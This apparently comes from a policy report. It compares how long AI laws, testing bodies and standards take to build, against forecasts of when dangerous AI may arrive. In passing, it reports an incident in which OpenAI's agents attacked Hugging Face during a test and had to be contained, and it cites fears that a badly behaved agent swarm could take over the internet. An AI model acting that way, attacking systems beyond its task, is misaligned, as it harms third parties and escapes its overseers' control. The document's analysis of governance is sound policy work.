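| New statute | Brazil, May 2023 | Pending at 43 | | | |
| New statute | Britain, promise of July 2024 | No bill at 29 | | | |
| Amendment | Digital Omnibus on AI, November 2025 | 8 | 12 (new ban) | | |
| Amendment | GDPR procedural rules, July 2023 | 29 | | | |
| Consensus standard | EN 18286, May 2023 | 38 | 41 | None | None |
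| Voluntary text | EU Code of Practice, September 2024 | 9 | None | None | None |
| Voluntary text | NIST framework, January 2021 | 25 | None | None | None |
| Crisis agency | TSA, September 2001 | 2 | 14 | | |
| Crisis agency | US Department of Homeland Security, September 2001 | 14 | 18 | | |
| Crisis agency | Japan's nuclear regulator, March 2011 | 15 | 18 | | |
| Crisis agency | EU bank supervisor, June 2012 | 16 | 29 | | 55 to 66 |

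Two of the durations have generous endpoints. China's 26 months ends with Shanghai officials summoning the operator of a companion app, which is a mild binding result, and California's 33 months ends with a lawsuit that the state could mostly have brought under older law. The Digital Services Act's 43 months ends with TikTok's binding commitments, and the Act's first fine came at 59 months.

The durations differ a good deal by kind of instrument:

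- Testing bodies created by executive decision reached a first test or published result within about a year.
- The two sets of rules issued under existing law began to bind companies after 3 months in the United States and 4 in China.
- New statutes that place duties on companies took between 9 and 51 months to become law, and at least 23 months to start binding anyone.
- The one finished European AI standard took 41 months to gain legal effect.
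- First fines under the new laws came no sooner than 55 months after the start.

Most of the wait for a first fine came before the regulator could impose one. France fined Google seven months after the GDPR's duties began, and the Commission fined X about 27 months after the Digital Services Act's duties first bound the largest platforms. The AI Office may also get a binding result without a fine, because the Omnibus lets it accept commitments from companies and make them binding, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). TikTok's commitments took only 15 weeks.

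### What accounts for the spread

Inherited capacity, the number of bodies that must agree, the demands of the rule and political urgency could all affect these durations. These factors tend to vary together, so it is impossible to tell from China's four months which of them mattered. Some comparisons hold most of them constant.

Two predictions about the same British research funder indicate how much time insiders think a new body can save by starting inside an existing organisation. When the government planned the funder, modelled on an American agency, former science minister Jo Johnson said that a separate body would need "at least 18 months" to get going. He and Mark Walport said it could take just three months inside UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, Research Professional News reported. Walport was the first head of UK Research and Innovation, so he had a reason to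 favour it.

Inheriting staff does not help a new body much if it lacks money. The UK Health Security Agency took over much of its work from earlier bodies, but the Institute for Government found that financial uncertainty and big cuts in its first year hampered recruitment, even at board level.

There is better evidence on how the number of bodies that must agree affects speed. Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, analysed every proposal for binding EU law made between 1984 and 1994. Decisions came faster where a large majority of governments was enough and slower where the European Parliament took part, and these two features had by far the largest effects. Golub (2007) argued that methodological problems made the conclusions of four studies using this kind of analysis unreliable. But his own model also found that majority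 voting sped up the most important types of law, so that part of the result looks fairly safe.

The number of bodies cannot fully explain the durations, though, because the same Council of national governments took 40 months to settle its position on the GDPR and 19 months on the AI Act.

The AI Act is a good test of how much a rule's demands affect its timing, because its parts have the same starting date and legislators. The bans applied after 45 months, but the high-risk duties will apply only after 79 and 87 months. A company can obey a ban by not selling something, but the high-risk duties need standards, assessors and national authorities. These duties were postponed after the Act had passed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Omnibus cites late standards and late national authorities as the reasons. Legislators chose fixed new dates, so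 the duties will begin even if the remaining standards are late again.

The best evidence on urgency is *In the shadow of the European Council* (Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, 2026), which followed 2,139 EU legislative proposals between 1999 and 2024. It counts a proposal as crisis-related if the Commission presented it as a response to one of seven crises, such as Covid-19 or the invasion of Ukraine. In one of its models, such a proposal was about 78 per cent more likely to pass in any given month than an otherwise similar one. Two packages of economic rules from the eurozone crisis took 405 and 545 days, compared with an average of 639. None of the seven crises was about technology, so the result may not apply to an AI incident.

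When national leaders named a proposal as a priority at a summit, it tended to pass sooner, but only if they did so early. The effect had gone after about 30 months.

The EU can also legislate without Parliament's approval in some emergencies, and did so 14 times between 2019 and 2024. The treaty reserves this route mainly for helping member states with supply shortages, natural disasters and other exceptional events beyond their control. A government hit by an AI disaster might qualify for help, but the route looks badly suited to a permanent law on AI developers.

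### Thirty-nine months to pass, eight to amend

The same three institutions passed the AI Act in 39 months and amended it in eight, so the number of bodies cannot explain the difference. Bressanelli and colleagues found no significant difference in speed between new laws and amendments over the whole period they studied, after allowing for complexity and other features. Since December 2009 new laws have, if anything, passed slightly faster. Their measure of complexity, the number of clauses in a proposal's preamble, may already capture some of what makes new laws slow. Even so, the difference between a new law and an amendment doesn't seem enough to explain a 31-month gap.

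The GDPR's procedural rules support the same conclusion. Like the Omnibus, they adjusted an existing law, but they had no deadline and took 29 months, whereas the Omnibus had to pass by August 2026. Pala (2026) reported in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that lawmakers fast-tracked the Omnibus because industry and governments doubted that companies and regulators would be ready.

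The Omnibus also reduced most companies' obligations, which could explain its speed just as well. Its ban on sexual deepfakes is slight evidence that the deadline explains the speed, because legislators added a new prohibition and still met the date. Two amendments are too few to settle the question.

The Omnibus took eight months, which is fast by EU standards. Between 2019 and 2024, laws agreed at first reading, the earliest stage, took 17 months on average, and those that needed a second reading took 39 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). Parliament concluded 118 of 415 files without the usual three-way negotiations in those years, compared with 28 of 401 in the previous term, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025). One reason for the increase was more frequent use of the urgent procedure. The Omnibus was quick even though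 it did go through three-way negotiations.

### The trap of counting only finished laws

Suppose ten governments publish AI bills on the same day. A year later, three have passed and seven are still in committee. Someone who looks only at the finished laws will conclude that an AI law takes less than a year, because the other seven have no duration yet. The average will be too short, and the error will be worst for a new subject like AI, where many bills are recent.

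Schulz and König criticised an earlier study of EU lawmaking for using a method that could not include undecided proposals. Dropping them biased the estimates.

Statisticians call an unfinished duration "censored". Brazil's AI bill, for example, has taken at least 43 months, though its final duration is unknown. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is a standard way of using such partial information. It goes through the months in order and, at each one in which a law passes, counts the bills that were still pending just before and calculates what share of them passed. An unfinished bill counts as pending until the last month for which its status is known, and then drops out of the count.

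In symbols, if *n* bills are pending just before a given month and *d* of them pass in it, then

share still pending = previous share × (1 − *d*/*n*)

The median is the first month in which the share still pending falls to half or less.

### The estimate worked by hand

Among the cases in this report, Japan, Canada, the EU, Brazil and South Korea have put a broad AI bill before a legislature. Each duration ends when the law passes, because some laws take effect long afterwards. The EU's is 37 months, ending when it signed the AI Act on 13 June 2024, according to EUR-Lex. Counting to the act's entry into force would add two months. South Korea's figure is the minimum possible given that its first bills date from 2020.

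| Month | Event | Pending just before | Calculation | Share still pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Japan passes its law | 5 | 1 × 4/5 | 80% |
| 31 | Canada's bill dies and drops out | 4 | No change | 80% |
| 37 | The EU passes its law | 3 | 0.80 × 2/3 | 53% |
| 43 | Brazil's bill, still pending, drops out | 2 | No change | 53% |
| 48 | South Korea passes its law | 1 | 0.53 × 0/1 | 0% |

The three finished laws took 3, 37 and 48 months, a median of 37. Including the unfinished bills raises the median to 48. The final drop to zero occurs because South Korea's bill was the only one left in the calculation when it passed. It does not mean that every bill passed, since Brazil's has not.

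The method also assumes that a bill that drops out would have had the same chance of passing later as the bills that remained. This is reasonable for Brazil but false for Canada, whose bill was dead. One remedy is to time the country instead of the bill, which keeps Canada in the count for the 54 months it has waited for an AI law. The share still pending is then 60 per cent after the EU's law and 30 per cent after South Korea's.

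Other choices change the answer more:

| How the cases are counted | Median, finished laws only | Median, Kaplan-Meier |
|---|---|---|
| The five bills above | 37 | 48 |
| Canada still waiting at 54 months | 37 | 48 |
| Britain (29 months) and China (42) added, timed from their governments' promises | 37 | 48 |
| South Korea timed from its new parliament (7 months) | 7 | 37 |
| South Korea left out | 20 | 37 |

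Timing South Korea's law from the start of its new parliament in 2024 lowers the median for finished laws from 37 months to 7. The Kaplan-Meier median falls less, from 48 months to 37, because it accounts for unfinished bills. Starting in 2024 also makes the mistake of leaving out unsuccessful bills, since it excludes the one that lapsed that year.

Five cases are still too few to prove much. The usual margin-of-error formula gives the 53 per cent figure a 95 per cent range of about 5 to 100 per cent. The formula is unreliable with so few cases, but a better one would still give a wide range. The five cases were also not chosen at random. They are prominent bills that people wrote about, often because they were contested, so they may leave out countries that quietly passed a short AI law or dropped a draft.

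The five AI bills have moved slowly compared with ordinary EU legislation. The laws that passed in Bressanelli and colleagues' data took 21 months on average, and only a tenth, including the AI Act, took more than three years. Of all the proposals they followed, 17.7 per cent were still pending after 30 months, compared with an estimated 80 per cent of the AI bills. Their main analysis leaves out 260 proposals that the EU withdrew or rejected, about a tenth of the total, but including them gave very similar results.

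AI bills may really be that much slower, since they are complicated and create new powers, and Bressanelli and colleagues found that both features slow a law down. Unfinished bills can also lapse in Canada and South Korea, which rarely happens to EU proposals. Five bills are too few to show how much of the gap comes from AI and how much from where the bills were introduced.

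## Whether these durations mean governance must start years early

Lead times alone cannot tell a government when to start. A country that needs five years to build a regulator can safely wait if the danger is 30 years away, and an early start gains nothing if the regulator turns out to be useless. The case for starting years early needs four claims to be true at once:

1. It takes years to set up the governance of advanced AI.
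2. Governments cannot cut that time enough once the danger is obvious.
3. The danger may arrive before they would have finished.
4. What they build early will still be useful when it arrives.

The historical cases are good evidence of how long governance takes to build and some evidence of whether it is useful. They provide no evidence about when dangerous AI will arrive, for which there are only forecasts.

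### Slow laws and quick testers

Winter and Bullock write that "institutional lead times are long". They say it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and information-sharing, and design legal powers that are lawful and flexible. The evidence supports them on legal powers. The median time to pass for the five broad AI bills compared earlier was 48 months, counting the unfinished ones. They are about half right on experts and testing. Britain was testing models eight months after it announced its taskforce, but took another year to publish its first findings from a pre-release test.

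Governments need to start years early if they want to stop a company from doing something, but the case for starting early is much weaker if they want to know what a model can do. Judged on speed alone, they should start on laws early and could leave testing bodies until later. Britain, Japan and the United States started with testing bodies, for the sensible reasons that these cost little and few companies object to them. All three started on them in good time, but Britain and the US federal government have barely begun on the laws, which take longer.

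### Acting in a hurry

A sceptic can accept these durations and still prefer to wait. Waiting works if a government can act between the first convincing sign of danger and the first serious harm, so the length of that interval matters more than how long laws and institutions usually take to build.

If the convincing sign was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, governments may have had little time to respond. That September, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he worried a more capable but equally badly behaved swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He meant a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, which he thought could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, gave no probability. On his dates, the harm would come between March and September 2027, 8 to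 14 months after the attack. A government starting from nothing in July 2026 could have had a new testing team by then if it moved as fast as Britain did, but it could not have had a new law with enforcement powers at anything like the EU's pace.

Sceptics can point to some fast responses. The United States put a reporting duty on AI developers in three months, the EU banned sexual deepfake tools within a year of the Grok scandal, and Washington restricted Anthropic's models with export controls. Each government used or amended a law it already had. Rich countries usually have an existing law they can adapt, so governments can sometimes act quickly.

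They hurry badly, though, and two of the best-known sceptics of AI catastrophe explain why. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* in May 2026. They call a government response "extraordinary" to the extent that it does three things:

- restricts an activity because of harms that people expect but have not seen
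- puts the burden on companies that make a tool, when other people would misuse it
- bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency order

They think such measures are costly and tend to escalate. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting a model gains a few months at most. They would rather governments invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their examples include finding security holes in hospitals and power grids before attackers do, and screening orders for synthetic biology products.

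But resilience also takes time to build, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government is not known for its competence at these. An emergency order is tempting because it needs only the president. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that policymakers must either invest heavily in resilience or be forced into measures that are more onerous and less effective. Their warning is very close to the lead-time argument, even though they don't expect AI to escape human control.

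Winter and Bullock fear something similar if the US government takes over the most advanced AI research, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has predicted will happen from around 2027 or 2028. They are less certain than he is, but if he is right, they expect officials to rush their preparations at the last minute.

### How soon the danger might come

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for patience mainly because they expect AI to take effect slowly. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity, computers and the internet. Each took decades to change the economy, because people had to invent uses for it, build products and reorganise their work. They expect most of AI's benefits and risks to come from its deployment, so they think faster progress in the laboratory does not bring the consequences much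 closer. In slides in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan puts the transformative effects "over decades" and describes preparation for catastrophic risks as on track, with work still to do.

This argument is persuasive about jobs and growth but less so about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in the 2026 essay, noting that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but thought the cyber and biological risks made AI abnormal.

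The July attack poses a problem for another part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They argued that companies would not give an AI system access to important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones, and that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail those earlier tests. But OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that nobody was hurt, that the company contained the agents, and that engineers in every industry learn from such accidents. The facts fit both readings, but the incident does show that some harm can come before deployment, which their timetable mostly leaves out.

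They also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues unintended goals with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They define a risk as speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and more research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The example also supports the case for starting early. Astronomers could settle the matter quickly because they already had telescopes, and a government without people who can test models has no equivalent.

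Forecasts differ by decades, partly because the forecasters are predicting different things:

- In April 2026 two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes estimates of AI progress, gave medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an "automated coder", an AI that could do all the programming at a leading AI company.
- In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that if current trends last only a year or two longer, they will probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". That would mean mid-2027 to mid-2028.
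- The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. Its definition was demanding. The AI would have to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The table shows when a government that started in December 2026 would finish, based on four durations from the cases, and compares those dates with the two medians for an automated coder. It treats mid-year as June.

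| What a government starts | Months | Ready in | If the date is mid-2028 | If the date is mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A testing body, at Britain's pace | 8 | August 2027 | 10 months early | 34 months early |
| A crisis agency, at the pace of Japan's nuclear regulator | 18 | June 2028 | Just in time | 24 months early |
| A technical standard, at the pace of EN 18286 | 41 | May 2030 | 23 months late | 1 month early |
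| A law with enforcement powers, at the AI Act's pace | 63 | March 2032 | 45 months late | 21 months late |

If the expert panel's date is right, all four would be ready at least 17 years early, and a government could wait until about October 2044 to propose its law. To meet a mid-2030 deadline, it should have proposed the law by March 2025, and to meet a mid-2028 deadline, by March 2023.

A median forecast is also a poor deadline, because a government that finishes on the median date has, according to that forecast, an even chance of being late. To have a 90 per cent chance of being ready, it would have to finish years earlier. The argument for starting early therefore needs only a real possibility of early danger. To rebut it, a sceptic has to show that danger by 2030 is very unlikely, not just that 2050 is the most likely date.

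Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can do this sort of calculation properly. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. The estimates are therefore personal judgements, and they vary by orders of magnitude. This is as good a reason to distrust 2050 as it is to distrust the dates in the table's headings. Governments have a small record of how long institutions take to build, but very little idea of how long they have to build them.

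AI can become dangerous before it reaches the automated coder or AGI milestone. On 1 September 2026, before anyone's median forecast date for either milestone, OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach "Critical", the top level of cyber capability on the company's own scale. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK. Some of that rise may come from people reporting more, and the prime minister gave no breakdown when he announced it. But for cyber-attacks, the danger has already arrived within the time it takes to build governance.

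### If the EU had waited for ChatGPT

METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. The horizon grew at least 274-fold over those 36 months, doubling about every four and a half months.

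The Commission requested its first AI standards in May 2023 and cited the first finished one in October 2026, so nearly all of that growth took place while a committee was writing a single document. The comparison is slightly unfair because EN 18286 covers quality management, most of which does not expire when models improve. METR's tests also consist largely of software work, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The delay would have mattered much more for a standard for testing what models can do, and the committee has not finished one of those.

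A better test is to imagine that the Commission had proposed the AI Act only after ChatGPT's release, when many governments first paid attention to AI, and that the EU had then moved at the same pace as it actually did. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and about 100 million people were using it within two months, according to the Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy*.

| Step | Months after proposal | What happened | If the EU had started at ChatGPT's release |
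|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 0 | April 2021 | November 2022 |
| Entry into force | 39 | August 2024 | February 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 51 | August 2025 | February 2027 |
| Enforcement powers | 63 | August 2026 | February 2028 |

On the day of OpenAI's declaration, this later Act would have existed for six months without placing any duty on the company. The Commission, which actually gained its enforcement powers 30 days before the declaration, would have gained them almost 18 months after it.

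One way to resist this conclusion is to shorten the 24-month transition before enforcement. Legislators frightened by ChatGPT might have cut it to nothing, and enforcement could then have started in February 2026, before the July attack and the September declaration. But the Commission would have had no finished code of practice and few testers. A 12-month transition would have put enforcement in February 2027, after both events.

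The other is to ask what the Act's early start has achieved. By early December 2026 it had led to questions but no orders, while Washington had taken a model offline without any such law. The example therefore shows that a 2022 start would have been too late for the "empowered" milestone, but it doesn't yet show that being on time made anybody safer.

### Rules written too soon

The EU started early enough, but it was preparing for different products, and legislators had to add the rules for general-purpose models halfway through. The counterfactual leaves this out, though it helps the sceptics' case.

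David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but cannot foresee its effects, and by the time they can see the effects, the technology is hard to change. Amodei's June essay cites this "Collingridge dilemma" to explain why he did not want detailed safety laws in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic believed then that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them.

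He supports this with Anthropic's experience under its voluntary safety policy. If the company gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, he writes, a very likely result is that trivial ones take up 95 per cent of the compliance work while major risks turn out to be missing from the list. He says this has happened several times. The 95 per cent looks like a figure of speech, and a company has obvious reasons to dislike fixed rules, but the general point is still believable because Anthropic wrote the list itself and wanted it to work. In January, Amodei had warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that overly prescriptive laws could become "safety theater", with tests that waste time and make safety laws look silly.

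Winter and Bullock's historical example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and think rules based on predicting risk are poorly suited to AI, because the risks are so hard to identify before people use a system. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell takes this to mean that AI safety laws passed now would be premature and would solve the wrong problems.

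Existing laws show signs of this, such as the doubts about whether the EU AI Act covers incidents during testing. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds key limitations in the Act's reporting duty and argues that regulators must interpret it in light of its purpose to keep similar incidents from going unreported. Even a well-aimed rule can produce mere paperwork. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published in his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety efforts are badly inadequate, points out that the company wrote one safety framework for California's law and keeps another for its own use. He worries that any company could game a compulsory risk report in this way.

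The usual reply is that a law can be adjusted as people learn. Holden Karnofsky (2024) makes a careful case for this approach in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*. He agrees that premature regulation could be ill-conceived, and he thinks that research alone could take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI's risks. He therefore proposes releasing early versions of safety practices and continuing to improve them, as software companies do with their products. The practices he has in mind are companies' "if-then commitments", promises to add particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular ability.

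Legislatures cannot revise laws as quickly as software companies revise products. The fastest amendment among the cases, the Digital Omnibus, took eight months under a hard deadline, and the GDPR's procedural rules took 29. If capabilities double every four or five months, a law falls one or two doublings behind during a quick amendment and about six behind during a slow one. Karnofsky's approach can work for company policies and for guidance that a regulator can rewrite. It would work for a law only if the law let another body set the parts likely to change.

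The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act was still useful, because legislators later added the rules on general-purpose models to it. The Act is therefore evidence that legislators should start early but not rely on the first draft.

### Amodei's request for time

If institutions cannot speed up, AI companies could slow down. Amodei came to ask for roughly this during 2026, and his essays present the argument from the perspective of someone who changed his mind.

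Until then Anthropic had mainly backed transparency laws such as California's SB 53. He thought the evidence they produced could guide stricter rules later. In June he decided it was time for those stricter rules. He wanted compulsory outside testing of the most advanced models for four risks: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. He also wanted the government to have the power to block a model that fails. He compared this with the way the United States regulates aircraft.

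By Dario Amodei's own dates, waiting has left Congress little time to act. California took 23 months to go from its first bill on advanced models to a law in force, and that law was much milder than the one he proposed. If Congress had started on his plan in June 2026 and moved as fast as California, testing would have begun in May 2028, near the end of the period in which he expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses". Sceptics are right that a testing law drafted in 2023 would have contained mistakes, but Congress would have been debating the subject for five years by May 2028.

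In September Amodei asked directly for more time, writing that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it to make their systems safer. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies should pace frontier AI development and that Elon Musk said Amodei was right.

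A delay of a year or two would be long enough to build some institutions but not others. Twelve months would be enough for a testing body, and 24 for a crisis agency or a state law at California's pace. Even 24 months would be too short for a technical standard or a second AI Act. If legislators wait until the extra time is nearly over, they will gain nothing from it.

Amodei also wrote that a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. This is plausible for laboratory research, but it overlooks legislation, which could have begun without better models. Three more years would have covered all but three of the 39 months the EU took to get from proposal to law.

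In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including limits on how fast AI may improve itself. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), one measure might make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, thinks Amodei's proposals are too weak and wants to ban AI that people cannot control.

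A wait of two or three months is long enough for an existing testing team to examine a model, but far too short to build such a team. So even the slowdown that Amodei now proposes works only in countries that have prepared for it.

### Capacity before detailed rules

People who otherwise disagree about AI policy want governments to build some things now. Narayanan and Kapoor list "no regret" measures that would help whichever view of AI is right, including more technical expertise in government, transparency duties, reports of adverse events, early warning systems and whistleblower protections. Winter and Bullock, who think transformative AI may be close, want much the same. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, warned in 2024 against overly restrictive rules but still recommended hiring AI experts into government and requiring companies to report incidents. In *A.I. Is a National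 Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (2026), Dean Ball and a co-author from the other party, who had each guided AI policy under a different president, agreed that there were clear steps both parties could support and that Washington "lacks urgency".

The lead-time argument is strongest for these measures, because they cost little if the danger turns out to be different or never comes. Britain's institute spends about £66 million a year, so ten years would cost £660 million, or roughly $900 million. If the botnet that Amodei fears would do $200 billion of damage, the institute would pay for itself by lowering the chance of one such event in those ten years by a little under half a percentage point. Nobody knows whether it would, but the required reduction is small enough that funding the institute can be justified without a confident forecast.

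Detailed rules do badly on the same test. Companies have to obey them whether or not the danger appears, and some may be pointless. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on moral grounds that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection applies to requiring a licence for every new model, but hardly to hiring testers with public money.

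The cases also show that it is easier to redirect staff than to change a statute. Britain gave its taskforce a new purpose in a few months, while the EU needed years to write general-purpose models into its law. But a hostile or indifferent government can redirect staff just as easily, as happened at the American testing centre.

Governments need to start work on legislation now, as well as on testing, because legal powers took the longest to establish. A government that builds its testing capacity in 2026 but waits for proof before it legislates will know what is wrong with a model and have no lawful way to stop its release. Britain is already close to that position.

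The way around this is to pass the powers early and leave the details open. A law can let a regulator demand information, test a model and delay its release, and let the regulator decide which models and which tests. Winter and Bullock's "flexible" authorities work this way. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a June framework from Anthropic that would initially cover only developers that train models above a set amount of computation and have large AI revenues or research budgets. Those thresholds would be reviewed at least once a year, and a measure of what models can do would eventually replace the computation limit. A yearly review is realistic only if officials can change the thresholds without new legislation.

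The best remaining objection to building early is that an official with open-ended power to block dangerous models could also block a model because of which company made it. Washington's treatment of Anthropic's models in 2026 seemed to depend more on rivalries among the president's advisers than on the testers' findings. Amodei wants to confine the blocking power to his four risks and add protections against political favouritism. Courts, published reasons and a right of appeal would also help, although appeals have kept Ireland's privacy fines unpaid for years. Legislators need time to balance these powers and safeguards, and they are more likely to do it well when they are not responding to a disaster.
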